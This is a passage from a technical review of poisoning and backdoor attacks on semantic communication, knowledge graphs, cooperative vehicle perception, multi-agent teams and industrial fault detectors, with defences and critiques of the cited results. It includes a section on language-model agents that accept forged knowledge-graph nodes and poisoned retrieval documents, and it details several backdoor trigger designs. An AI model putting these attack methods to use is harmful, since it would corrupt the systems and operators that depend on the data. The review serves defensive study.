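Only false triples used in training are training-time poisoning in the strict sense. *Cognitive Semantic Communication Systems Driven by Knowledge Graph* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that such triples could damage. Its receiver repairs transmission errors using a model trained on about 1.08 million triples. If "I eat apple" arrives as "I eat knife", the model gives the received triple a low score and the receiver looks for a better one. For each of the triple's three parts, the receiver finds the three graph entries whose codes most resemble what arrived. It then scores all 27 combinations and keeps the highest-scoring one.

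Training raises the scores of triples in the graph and lowers the scores of wrong examples, which the system creates by swapping the subject or object of a listed triple. If valve A feeds tank 3 but the graph falsely lists (valve A, feeds, tank 2), a swap could produce (valve A, feeds, tank 3), and training would then lower the score of the true triple. A correct message about tank 3 could arrive without bit errors and the receiver could still "correct" it to tank 2. Zhou, Li and colleagues did not test false triples, so this is an inference from their algorithm. According to *RAG Safety* (2025), most research on poisoned knowledge graphs concerns trained models of this kind, and typically adds false triples to make the model mispredict facts about a chosen subject.

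Correcting the graph would not repair a model trained on a false entry until somebody retrained the model. A false entry that devices only look up is easier to fix, because the error stops once the operator finds the entry and corrects every copy. Records of each entry's source and the ability to roll back changes would help the operator do this.

A knowledge base can drift without an attacker, for instance when a device misses an update. *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), a survey of satellite and airborne systems, finds that none of the studies it reviews addresses how to set up a knowledge base on a new node, monitor it for drift or reconcile copies that have diverged. Most assume the knowledge is already correct and identical at both ends. *Knowledge Sharing-enabled Semantic Rate Maximization for Multi-cell Task-oriented Hybrid Semantic-Bit Communication Networks*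 (2025) notes the same assumption in several designs, although it cites methods that periodically delete outdated or incorrect entries.

More frequent updates reduce drift but use more radio capacity and computing power. *Drift-Aware Adaptive Semantic Codec Update Strategy for Dynamic Semantic Communications* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for trained encoders and decoders, measuring a model's staleness by combining the update delay with the strength of the drift. In knowledge bases, more frequent updates would also spread a false entry from the source to every copy sooner. An attacker can deliberately cause drift by exploiting update delays or mismatched versions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this is hard to distinguish from ordinary drift.

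### A simulation with 15% false triples

*AI Driven Semantic Protocol Attacks on 6G* (Tahenni, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attack on a 6G semantic system that replaces 7,230 of the 48,200 triples (15%) in a graph of 12,450 entities with false ones. The simulation combines this attack with context injection, which makes small changes to the encoder's input, and reward manipulation, which adds noise to the feedback from which a routing program learns.

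The main results are for speech. PESQ is a standard score of speech quality, and scores below 2.5 count as unacceptable in the study. The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the wanted signal with the errors in it. The table shows each measure before and after the combined attack.

| Channel | Bit error rate | PESQ | Signal-to-distortion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | $5.3\times10^{-7}$ to $8.7\times10^{-4}$ | 4.2 to 1.8 | 24.5 to 11.2 dB |
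| Fading, no direct path | $3.9\times10^{-5}$ to $3.8\times10^{-3}$ | 3.9 to 1.3 | 19.8 to 7.4 dB |
| Fading, with a direct path | $1.9\times10^{-6}$ to $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | 4.1 to 2.1 | 22.3 to 14.6 dB |

The abstract gives a loss in signal-to-distortion ratio of up to 12.4 dB, the figure for fading without a direct path. The loss on the noise-only channel is larger, at 13.3 dB.

These results do not show what the false triples do by themselves. Tahenni and colleagues state that removing any one attack reduces the damage, but they give no figures for this and no undefended run with the triples alone. The nearest evidence comes from tests of their defence, which has four parts:

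- A detector looks for unusual combinations of signal quality, feature patterns and meaning.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, reconstructs suspicious messages. Training limits how much a small change in its input can alter its output.
- A graph guardian removes triples with low confidence scores, inconsistent dates or blacklisted entities. A neural network then looks for triples that do not fit the structure of the graph.
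- A routing defender caps the rewards that the routing program receives and reduces its trust in suspicious sources.

The researchers switched these parts on in different combinations while all three attacks ran over the fading channel without a direct path.

| Active parts | Bit error rate | PESQ | Signal-to-distortion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.8\times10^{-3}$ | 1.3 | 7.4 dB |
| Graph guardian | $3.1\times10^{-3}$ | 1.4 | 8.1 dB |
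| Autoencoder | $9.4\times10^{-4}$ | 2.3 | 14.2 dB |
| Detector and autoencoder | $3.8\times10^{-4}$ | 2.8 | 16.7 dB |
| Detector, autoencoder and graph guardian | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ | 3.0 | 18.1 dB |
| All four | $4.1\times10^{-5}$ | 3.2 | 19.0 dB |

Cleaning the graph on its own recovers only 0.7 dB of the 12.4 dB lost, and adding it to the detector and autoencoder recovers 1.4 dB. The autoencoder alone recovers 6.8 dB. The false triples therefore probably caused a small part of the damage, although this estimate is rough because the cleaning is imperfect and the other attacks could hide its benefit.

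Another table does have a row for knowledge-graph poisoning, but only with all four defences active. Its bit error rate and PESQ are identical to those for context injection and for the combined attack, so the row may not come from a separate run. A stronger version of the attack gives the false triples fake confidence scores of 0.87, just above the filter's threshold of 0.85. The defence then catches 79.3% of them, and PESQ falls to 2.8.

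It is also unclear why false facts would raise the bit error rate. The rate normally compares the bits sent with the bits received, and a false triple changes neither the transmitted signal nor the noise. The study's equations for the encoder, channel and decoder do not include the graph, and the study does not explain how a speech decoder would use a graph based on Freebase, a general database of facts. The simulation may count errors after the receiver has reconstructed the message, in which case a wrong "correction" like the one from tank 3 to tank 2 would count as bit errors. Alternatively, the manipulated rewards may cause messages to be sent over worse routes, in which case the false triples are not responsible for the higher rate.

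On the noise-only channel, the combined attack raised the bit error rate about 1,600-fold, which ordinary link monitoring should detect. This conflicts with the study's assumption that the attacks stay below conventional detection thresholds, unless the errors appear only after reconstruction. A clearer experiment would keep the channel fixed, poison only the triples, and count how many messages the receiver misinterprets at poisoning rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 15%.

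The defence looks weaker against a small attack, where the graph guardian could delete far more true triples than false ones. The guardian has an F1 score of 94.3%, which combines the share of false triples it catches with the share of its removals that are correct. If both shares are 94.3%, it would miss about 412 of the 7,230 false triples and delete about 412 true ones. If it deleted true triples at the same rate in a graph with only three false ones, it would delete about 485 true ones. Checking the whole graph is also slow. At 1,200 triples per millisecond, it would take about 40 milliseconds, compared with the reported delay of 4.7 milliseconds for the whole defence, so the guardian would have to check most triples in advance.

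The study also offers a mathematical guarantee of speech quality, but it covers only small changes to the autoencoder's input, not false triples. The overall figures also need some care, because the study reports a 99.4-fold improvement in bit error rate on the noise-only channel, while the error rates it lists (from $8.7\times10^{-4}$ to $4.9\times10^{-6}$) give an improvement of about 178-fold.

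### Language-model agents that consult poisoned knowledge

Experiments on language-model agents (programs in which a language model plans and uses tools) isolate the effect of false knowledge much better. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a working knowledge graph of software code, with about 42 million nodes, that agents query to learn, for instance, which function calls which. The researchers added three nodes, including one for a function that supposedly made user input safe but did not exist in the code. Before the change, an agent correctly answered that it could not confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it concluded that the protection was probably in place.

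In the main comparison, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each asked the same question 30 times, using a tool that returned the same false data. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in all 269 others. A repeat with a live poisoned database gave consistent results. The 269 acceptances include six answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim with caveats. Under a stricter rule that excludes those answers, that model's acceptance rate was 80%.

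The wording of the question strongly affected acceptance. The main test asked whether the software had protection against a particular attack. Asking three of the models for an open-ended security analysis instead reduced their acceptance rates to 3.3%, 6.9% and 55.2%. The quality of the forgery mattered too. The three models never accepted a function with a suspicious name, but always accepted one that followed the project's naming conventions. They mostly rejected entries that recommended obviously insecure code.

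An attacker may be able to add false claims to a graph by altering the documents it is built from, without writing to the graph directly. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker rewrites a few influential passages, and the false claims enter the graph when the system next rebuilds it. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *KEPo* that another attack on such systems has higher success rates than previous methods. Zhao and colleagues' base station also builds its graph from sample texts, so it could be open to the same kind of attack.

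In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) added one false document to a store of 8,651 technical write-ups that agents used to solve security problems. In tests on real software flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 adopted the false claim in all seven cases where it could not check the claim against either the material at hand or its own knowledge. It rejected the claim in all three cases involving well-known flaws. In one further case, an older model adopted the claim, but Opus 4.6 rejected it because it knew more about the software.

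Park and colleagues conclude that an agent's adoption of a claim depends on whether it has independent evidence against that claim. This is plausible, but the test is partly circular, because they classified the cases partly by whether the models had adopted the claims. In some tests, they also made the attack easier by giving the false document directly to the agent or withholding correct documents that would have competed with it.

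When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let agents search the source code as well as the graph, two of three models stopped trusting the false entry entirely, and the third trusted it in two of eight valid trials. Telling models to treat outside data with suspicion had no effect. Asking them afterwards to reconsider their answers made them doubt true and false data equally often. Seeing an earlier version of the graph helped them spot a new node, but not an altered property on an existing one. The simplest measure was to give agents read-only access, which stops an attacker from using them to change the graph but leaves other ways of writing to it.

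### How far this applies to wireless devices

These experiments show that a few false entries can mislead a capable language model even when its reasoning is sound. They do not give an error rate for a factory sensor or a roadside camera. The agents received the false data as text, without a radio channel or learned compression. They could also express doubt or look for more evidence, whereas a semantic decoder usually applies a fixed function and does neither. The experiments tested agents individually, so they did not measure how an error spreads between agents that share a graph. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most also concern single agents and that communication between agents is largely understudied.

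Independent evidence would probably be valuable here too. In the valve example, a reading from tank 3 would do what the source code did for the software agents. But the false entry makes that reading seem irrelevant, so the encoder leaves it out. An operator could have the sensor unit send a few readings, such as every tank's level once a minute, regardless of what the graph contains. This would reduce the compression but provide evidence that a false entry cannot suppress.

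## How one poisoned model affects many agents' decisions

Extra sensor readings can expose a false entry because they do not depend on it. A vote among several agents offers similar protection, as long as the agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose five roadside cameras each judge whether a junction is clear, and each is wrong in 5% of scenes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three cameras are wrong is

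$$\binom{5}{3}(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx 0.0012$$

The majority is therefore wrong about 0.12% of the time, roughly one-fortieth as often as a single camera.

If all five cameras run the same backdoored model and a vehicle with the trigger sticker drives into view of them all, they will all report an empty junction. The vote gives no protection, and an operator may even trust the result more than usual because it is unanimous.

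This worst case assumes that every camera has the backdoor and sees the sticker, and that the sticker always triggers the backdoor. If only two cameras can see the sticker, the majority is wrong when at least one of the other three makes an ordinary mistake, which happens about 14% of the time. If three can see it, the majority is always wrong. If all five can see it but it triggers the backdoor only 90% of the time, independently for each camera, the majority is wrong 99.1% of the time, so voting makes the attack more reliable, just as it normally makes correct decisions more reliable.

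A rare trigger can do this damage without much effect on any one camera's record. If the sticker appears in 1% of scenes, each camera's error rate rises from 5% to 5.95%, while the majority's rises almost tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.1%. More cameras would hardly help. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, gives the general result for a large number of voters $n$:

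$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\text{majority wrong})=P\big(p(S)<\tfrac12\big)$$

Here $S$ stands for the circumstances that all the voters share, and $p(S)$ is the probability that one voter is right in those circumstances. In the example, $p(S)$ is 0.95 in ordinary scenes and 0 in scenes with the sticker, so no number of cameras can bring the majority's error below 1%. The paper also converts $n$ voters whose errors have correlation $\gamma$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

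$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

The sticker gives the cameras' votes a correlation of about 0.16, so the vote share of a thousand cameras would vary as much as that of six independent ones.

### How much independence different models and sensors restore

An operator could buy the five cameras' models from three suppliers, with no supplier providing more than two. One poisoned model would then control at most two votes, and the majority would be wrong in about 14% of scenes with the sticker instead of all of them. This protection fails if the suppliers' models share a backdoor, which could happen if all three suppliers trained on the same poisoned public dataset.

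Language models often make the same errors even when nobody has attacked them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A cautious operator would therefore not assume that different brands of semantic encoder make independent errors.

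Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are sceptical of some common objections to having everyone rely on one algorithm, but find more force in the objection that a single algorithm is informationally worse. The voting example is a simple case, since four more copies of a model that has already misread the sticker add no information. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies whether an organisation with only one dataset can still train several accurate models that rarely all fail at once. Such models could help a factory or city with a single source of pictures, although poison in that source could still reach all of them.

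A different kind of sensor is probably a better safeguard than a different model. A radar does not respond to a printed sticker, and a wire loop under the road detects a car by its metal. But if the radar's readings pass through the same backdoored decoder as the pictures, the decoder can discard both. The vehicles in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) have different encoders, but a translation module converts their features into a common format before the receiving vehicle combines them. Poison in that module, or in the network that combines the features, could still affect all the vehicles.

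### Four routes from the model to the decision

A poisoned model can affect a decision in four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route | What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The receiver misclassifies a message | Experiments on semantic communication, including one with two users |
| False reconstruction | The receiver sees a convincing but false picture | Experiments on semantic links; a separate experiment on driving |
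| Agents building on each other's output | One agent treats another's error as fact | Surveys argue for it; experiments cover altered messages and simulated teams |
| Retraining on corrupted output | A new model learns the old model's errors | Experiments on image generators and language models |

A shared encoder can spread wrong labels widely because many classifiers may depend on it. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attacker who plants backdoors in an image encoder and releases it for others to download. Classifiers built on this encoder inherit the backdoors, but their accuracy on clean images stays about the same. The classifiers work separately, so the experiments do not cover agents that vote on a decision or communicate over a radio channel.

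### A backdoor that affects one of two users

Sagduyu and colleagues' two-transmitter experiment, published in June 2026, is the clearest test of how a shared system can fail for one user but not another. Each transmitter encodes a CIFAR-10 image as 100 complex numbers, and the receiver's image decoders and label classifiers all work from the combined signal $y$.

The attacker's trigger is a fixed pattern $x_t$ of 100 random complex numbers, which reaches the receiver through its own fading channel $h_t$:

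$$y^{(t)}=y+h_tx_t$$

Each training step is clean or poisoned at random. A poisoned step adds the trigger and changes only the second transmitter's label, so both picture decoders still learn the correct pictures. After training, the attacker sends the trigger waveform again to activate the backdoor.

Sagduyu and colleagues plot the attack's success rates but don't give the numbers. They describe the rates as high across a wide range of trigger strengths and poisoning rates. For the first transmitter, the success rate stays near chance throughout that range.

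The backdoor is barely noticeable on clean traffic. Average accuracy falls by 0.07%, PSNR by about 0.12 dB and SSIM by about 1.35%. The accuracy figure averages the two transmitters, so if the second one accounts for the whole loss, its accuracy falls by only about 0.14%.

Timing is the attack's main practical weakness, although training with varied offsets largely reduces it. Training over five possible offsets kept 94.60% of the perfectly timed success rate, and training over ten kept 91.52%. These percentages are relative, so the actual success rates could have been lower. Each offset is one transmission slot and the message takes 100 slots, so the attacker still has to time the waveform to within about a tenth of a message.

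The defence, trigger-aware training, alternates defensive training steps with clean and poisoned ones. In a defensive step, the operator injects a trigger waveform into the received signal but keeps the correct labels and pictures as targets for both transmitters, so the networks learn to give the right output despite the trigger.

With the defence, the attack's success rate fell close to chance at every trigger strength and poisoning rate tested. Compared with the system without attack or defence, average accuracy was 0.32% higher, PSNR 1.01 dB higher and SSIM 9.37% higher. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that training on disturbed signals made the networks more robust in general. The additional training itself could also explain part of the gain, so a fair comparison would give the undefended system the same number of updates.

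It is less clear why the defence works. The paper describes the defensive waveforms as independently generated, without knowledge of the attacker's exact trigger, but its equations use the same symbol for both. If the waveforms are the same, the defensive steps directly contradict the poisoned ones, which would explain why the backdoor fails. But two independent random patterns of 100 complex numbers share only about 1% of their power on average, so a flexible classifier could learn to ignore the operator's patterns and still respond to the attacker's. The defence is much more useful if it works with unrelated waveforms, and a test that varied their similarity to the trigger would show whether it does.

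The operator also has to apply the defence during the same training that the attacker is poisoning. That might suit an operator who trains on signals from untrusted sources, but a customer who buys a finished model would need to apply it afterwards, which the experiment did not test.

### From a false picture to a wrong action

A false reconstruction can mislead several agents at once if they all receive it. Yang and colleagues designed SemBugger partly for such one-to-many communication, but their experiments measure the reconstructed pictures, not the decisions of a group of receivers.

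*BadDreamer* (2026) measures the next step, from a false scene to a wrong action. It attacks a video world model that predicts what a self-driving car will see next, which a separate driving module uses to choose a path. Poisoned training examples plant a backdoor that makes the model erase a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from the predicted scene. The driving module steers around an oncoming rider when the prediction is clean. The attack corrupted the prediction in 92.5% of cases and the final driving action in 86.2%. If every wrong action followed from a false scene, about 93% of false scenes led to a wrong action.

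The backdoor was less selective than an attacker would want. A rider in blue clothes produced the wrong action in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Some of these may be ordinary driving errors, but error rates this high could let testers notice the fault without knowing the trigger. The experiment used no radio link or learned compression, but it suggests that the vanishing objects in *CSBA*, the backdoor for connected vehicles, could cause unsafe driving, because a planning module cannot respond to objects missing from its input.

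### When agents build on each other's output

Zhang and colleagues argue that corrupted meaning can spread from agent to agent and cause correlated errors, a threat they call underexplored. The argument is reasonable, but the works they cite for spread and amplification are overviews of semantic networks and papers on privacy attacks, not poisoning experiments.

Relays are a simple case. *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* explains that a message loses some information each time a relay rebuilds and re-encodes it. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-hop Parallel Image Semantic Communication* (2026) found that image quality in competing systems fell seriously as the number of relays grew. Its own method sends extra correction data on selected hops. Correcting the early hops kept quality stable for about 15 hops, after which quality declined.

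These experiments involved no attacker, but they suggest that the type of backdoor matters. A trigger that acts only on the final classifier has to survive every relay. If each relay preserved it 90% of the time, it would survive five relays 59% of the time. A backdoor that changes the picture needs to activate only at the first relay, because the remaining relays pass on the false picture as accurately as they would a true one. Forwarding the encoded message without rebuilding it avoids the accumulated loss, but a relay that cannot interpret the message cannot compare it with what its own sensors detect.

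In cooperative perception, vehicles broadcast features from their cameras or laser scanners, and each vehicle combines the features it receives with its own before detecting objects. This lets a car detect a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* that the most useful messages are the hardest for the receiving vehicle to verify, because they describe what it cannot see.

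Most experiments in this field alter messages while the vehicles are driving. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, found that one malicious message could badly degrade detection but did less harm as the number of honest agents grew. A simple average shows why this reassurance would not carry over to a poisoned encoder. If $m$ of $n$ vehicles send features shifted by $\delta$, the average shifts by

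$$\frac{m}{n}\,\delta$$

If five vehicles average their estimates and one attacker shifts its own estimate by $\delta$, the average shifts by $\delta/5$. If all five share a backdoored encoder and its trigger shifts each estimate by $\delta$, the average shifts by $\delta$. Adding a sixth vehicle that has the same encoder and sees the trigger does not reduce this shift.

Defences that look for dishonest vehicles are also limited against a poisoned encoder, because there may be no malicious vehicle to find when every vehicle runs its approved software correctly. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study such a defence in a system where every vehicle has the same encoder, fusion module and decoder. The attacker takes control of some vehicles and alters their features to hide real objects or invent false ones. The defence checks random groups of vehicles and estimates which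 are malicious. It needs an average of 2.5 checks per frame and restores detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack.

Checks based on agreement could make matters worse. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes how specially designed objects can cause such checks to lower trust in an honest vehicle. A poisoned majority could have the same effect without any special object. If four vehicles share a backdoored encoder and a fifth has a clean one, only the fifth detects the pedestrian, and the system may exclude its correct report because it disagrees with the others.

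Using different models also protects only partly against messages altered in transit. Tu and colleagues found that attacks were harder to transfer to an unknown model when agents share features than when the attacker changes the input directly. By 2026, Lin and colleagues had developed an attack designed to work on unseen models. It takes less than 56 milliseconds per message and evades two agreement-based defences nearly every time, though their own defence detects more than 90% of such attacks. Using different models should protect better against a backdoor, since a model that never learned the trigger would not be expected to respond to it.

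*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) traces how falsified features lead to dangerous driving, but again the attacker alters data on the road. *CSBA* plants a backdoor during training, but it targets the image that a vehicle transmits, not a joint decision. None of these studies measures what happens when several vehicles share a backdoored encoder and combine the features it produces.

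Research on teams of learning agents comes closer to measuring collective failure. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, plant a backdoor in a single member of a cooperating team. The trigger is a sequence of movements by an opponent, for example stepping back and forth at set distances over five time steps. The attacker searches recorded games for the situations with the lowest team reward and then rewards the backdoored agent $k$ for pushing its teammates towards them:

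$$r_t=-\sum_{i\ne k}\lVert \hat{o}_{i,t+1}-o_i^{\text{fail}}\rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{o}_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ observes after the malicious action, and $o_i^{\text{fail}}$ is what it would observe in the chosen failure. Another reward encourages actions that mislead the teammates. The attack had a high success rate against three training algorithms in two simulated environments, one based on the video game StarCraft, and normal performance changed little.

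An earlier version, *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows how one backdoored agent can make its team fail. Before the attack began, the clean teammates chose their actions in the same proportions as in an ordinary game. Once it began, their choices changed and the whole team died. The teammates had no backdoor and were reacting to a situation that the backdoored agent had created, so inspecting their models would reveal nothing wrong.

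In *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), one adversary activates backdoors in the other agents through a few actions that change what they observe. Fang and colleagues think planting backdoors in every agent would take an attacker considerable resources. But if all the agents load the same model, the attacker has to poison only that model. These game experiments do not include learned messages or a radio channel, so they are evidence of the general danger but do not give a success rate for attacks on semantic communication.

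### Retraining on corrupted output

Errors can outlast the model that produced them if an operator trains another model on its output. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) demonstrates this with image generators. The attacker poisons a generator so that its pictures of one category contain a hidden trigger. A user who requests pictures of every category to train a classifier receives poisoned examples of that one category and passes the backdoor to the classifier.

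Common poisoning attacks spread much less easily from one model to another. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that training language models on synthetic text was highly resistant to them, because the questions used to generate the text rarely contained a trigger or the poisoned topic. The poison spread only after the researchers embedded it in harmless-looking text, so that the model could reproduce it in answers to unrelated questions. The two results are consistent, since in both cases the poison spreads when it appears in the model's ordinary output.

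For semantic communication, the risk probably depends on what the operator saves. If the operator saves pictures with the old model's labels, every picture with the trigger becomes a new example with a false label. A trigger that appears in 0.1% of 100,000 saved pictures would supply 100 such examples, which might be too few to plant the backdoor again. If the operator saves rebuilt pictures from a system like *CSBA*, the trigger object is missing from them. A new model trained on these pictures might fail to recognise the object because none of them show it, but the model would not learn to erase it. No one has yet tested either case with a semantic encoder.

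### What average accuracy hides

The 0.07% loss in the two-transmitter experiment would not stand out in most monitoring systems. When there are many users, even one user's complete failure barely changes the average. If 1,000 users send equal amounts of traffic at 95% accuracy and one user's accuracy drops to 10%, the overall average falls by only 0.085 percentage points.

An operator should measure accuracy separately for each user, category and channel condition. With 100 users, ten categories and five channel conditions, there are 5,000 groups, and some will look bad by chance. But a few samples are enough to detect severe failures. At a normal error rate of 5%, four errors in a row have a probability of about 0.0006%, so testing each group once with four samples would produce about 0.03 false alarms on average. Repeated errors towards the same wrong label are even stronger evidence,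 because ordinary mistakes usually vary more.

These checks need correct answers from outside the system, and they work only if the trigger appears in the samples. If an attack changes the label but leaves the picture intact, a separate classifier could label the rebuilt picture for comparison. If the reconstruction itself is false, the operator needs the original picture or data from another sensor.

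Recording how often agents fail together is also useful. Five independent cameras with 5% error rates would all be wrong in about one scene in 3.2 million, so two or three such scenes among 100,000 in a month would point to a common cause. The cause might be fog or low sun, so the operator would have to check what the scenes have in common before blaming the model.

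## Failures in industrial systems

Measuring accuracy separately for each category requires examples with known answers from each one. Factories have plenty of normal readings but few recorded faults, so accuracy is hardest to check for faults, the most important category.

Industrial semantic communication is still at an early stage. *Semantic-Aware Communications in Industrial IoT* (Sofia, 2026) reports that researchers have shown federated training of semantic encoders with only 5 to 20 participants, using image data and stationary devices. None of the studies discussed below documents a real incident of a poisoned semantic model causing an industrial failure. Such an incident could easily be mistaken for an ordinary misreading, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has happened.

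Another limitation is that the experiments poison fault detectors, inspection systems, robot controllers and power forecasts without first sending the data through a learned encoder and decoder.

### Rare faults, local data and fast control

When faults are rare, a model learns what a fault is from only a few examples. The receiver described earlier places its boundary halfway between the average normal reading and the average fault reading. With 990 normal readings of 0 and ten fault readings of 10, the boundary is at 5. The table shows what happens if an attacker adds ten more readings.

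| Added readings | New boundary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten readings of 10, labelled "normal" | 5.05 | Almost none |
| Ten readings of 0, labelled "fault" | 2.5 | Harmless readings between 2.5 and 5 raise an alarm |
| Ten readings of 30, labelled "fault" | 10 | Faults below 10 go unnoticed |

The poison makes up about 1% of the data in every row, but half of the fault class in the last two rows. The readings of 30 could even be genuine severe faults with correct labels.

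Rare faults also make testing unreliable. If poisoning reduces the share of faults a detector catches from 95% to 70%, the detector will still catch all the faults in a five-fault test about 17% of the time.

Keeping raw data on the device removes another check. A factory vehicle in Sofia's example, like the roadside cameras, can send a few details about an obstacle, such as its type, position and distance, without the picture.

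Factories that jointly train a model without sharing data are also exposed to malicious participants. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) designed an attack on federated industrial image recognition. A generator produces poisoned images and automatically switches their labels, which makes the model mistake one chosen category for another with little effect on the main task. Robust aggregation can help, but Li and colleagues found that it helps less when participants' data differ. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) reports results on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset for detecting intrusions in industrial networks. Under the heaviest label flipping tested, accuracy was 67.8% with plain averaging and 89.4% with FLTrust.

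The need for fast responses limits what can be checked during operation. Sofia lists delays of a few milliseconds or less as the requirement for industrial control and robotics. If a controller waited 50 milliseconds for a server to check its decision, a conveyor moving at 2 metres per second would carry a part another 10 centimetres. Most checks therefore have to happen before deployment, on the device itself, or in separate safety hardware.

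### Missed faults

Suppose a vibration sensor on a motor encodes its readings for a server that detects worn bearings. If recordings of worn bearings get into the "normal" training data, the decoder may report a worn bearing as healthy, so nobody replaces it and it eventually seizes.

The best measurements of this kind of contamination come from a water-treatment testbed. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, used SWaT, a dataset of sensor readings and machine states recorded from a scaled-down treatment plant during normal operation and attacks. They trained 11 detectors to recognise normal operation, then added attack readings to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean training set.

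The table shows selected results. The F1 score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, and the largest loss is the worst result across three types of contamination.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Largest loss in F1 | Attack readings missed, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 | 20.3% |
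| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training readings | 0.876 | 0.660 | 13.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 | 22.6% |
| Principal component analysis | Error after reducing the data to its main patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 | 30.8% |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 41.6% |

Contamination of 1% reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.848 to about 0.335. A detector that labelled every reading an attack would have an F1 of about 0.22 on data with the same proportion of attacks as SWaT.

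A nearest-neighbour detector needs only a few attack readings in its training data to find a close match for the next one. Principal component analysis summarises all the readings together, so 1% of them have little influence. This makes it more stable, but it misses nearly a third of attack readings even when its training data are clean. The isolation forest is even more stable but misses over 40%.

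The experiment favours the attacker in one respect: Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so readings from the same attack could appear in both training and testing. At 1%, the neighbour-based detectors would have trained on roughly 500 attack readings, or about 14 for each of the 36 attacks in SWaT. The results therefore show that a detector can learn to accept an attack whose readings were labelled as normal in training, which is what a deliberate attacker would want, but they do not show that it would miss a new kind of attack.

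In another respect, the experiment favours the operator, because Ozbek and colleagues reset each detector's alarm threshold after contamination using clean validation data that included labelled attacks. Few factories would have such data.

Visual inspection systems can suffer similar contamination without an attacker. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that even rigorous manual screening leaves some defective samples in the training data. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that human inspectors can miss certain types of defect up to 25% of the time, and tests the effects of contamination on 15 categories of images. When defective items made up 16% of the training images, PatchCore, a common inspection method, became slightly worse at telling defective items from good ones, with its AUROC falling from 89.2% to 84.7%. AUROC is the probability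 that a defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. PatchCore's score for locating the defect fell much more, from 91.4% to 81.9%, with only 4% contamination.

The effect of contamination also depends on the product. In *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026), PatchCore's AUROC on transistors fell from 0.839 with 10% contamination to 0.701 with 20%, while a method designed for contaminated data still reached 0.874. These experiments used ordinary defects, but an attacker could plant only the type of defect they wanted the system to accept, which might need fewer images.

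Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a backdoor to hide voltage faults from a detector in a simulated distribution grid with 123 connection points. The attacker adds a faint, learned pattern to fault-free training data and leaves the labels correct. Later, a compromised node adds the pattern to data from a real fault, and the detector reports normal operation. They report that the attack succeeded when backdoor samples made up 10% of the training data and had stronger effects at higher shares, but they plot the results without giving exact success rates. Accuracy on clean data fell from 87% to 84%. They did not test whether the attack would cause physical damage, such as equipment damaged by excess voltage.

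The scarcity of faults also influences how attackers build backdoors. Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *BadSAD*, add small white squares to normal images because abnormal ones are scarce and varied. The detector they attack uses a network $\phi$ to turn an image $X$ into features, and raises an alarm when

$$\lVert \phi(X)-c\rVert^2 > \tau$$

where $c$ is the centre of the normal images' features and $\tau$ is a threshold. The backdoor moves defective images with the squares close enough to $c$ to pass. Cheng and colleagues explain that adding squares to normal images does not by itself ensure that the model learns the trigger, so their attacker also changes the training loss. They tested the method on digits, clothes and small photographs, not factory images. The need to change the loss makes it mainly a supplier's attack.

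### False alarms that stop production

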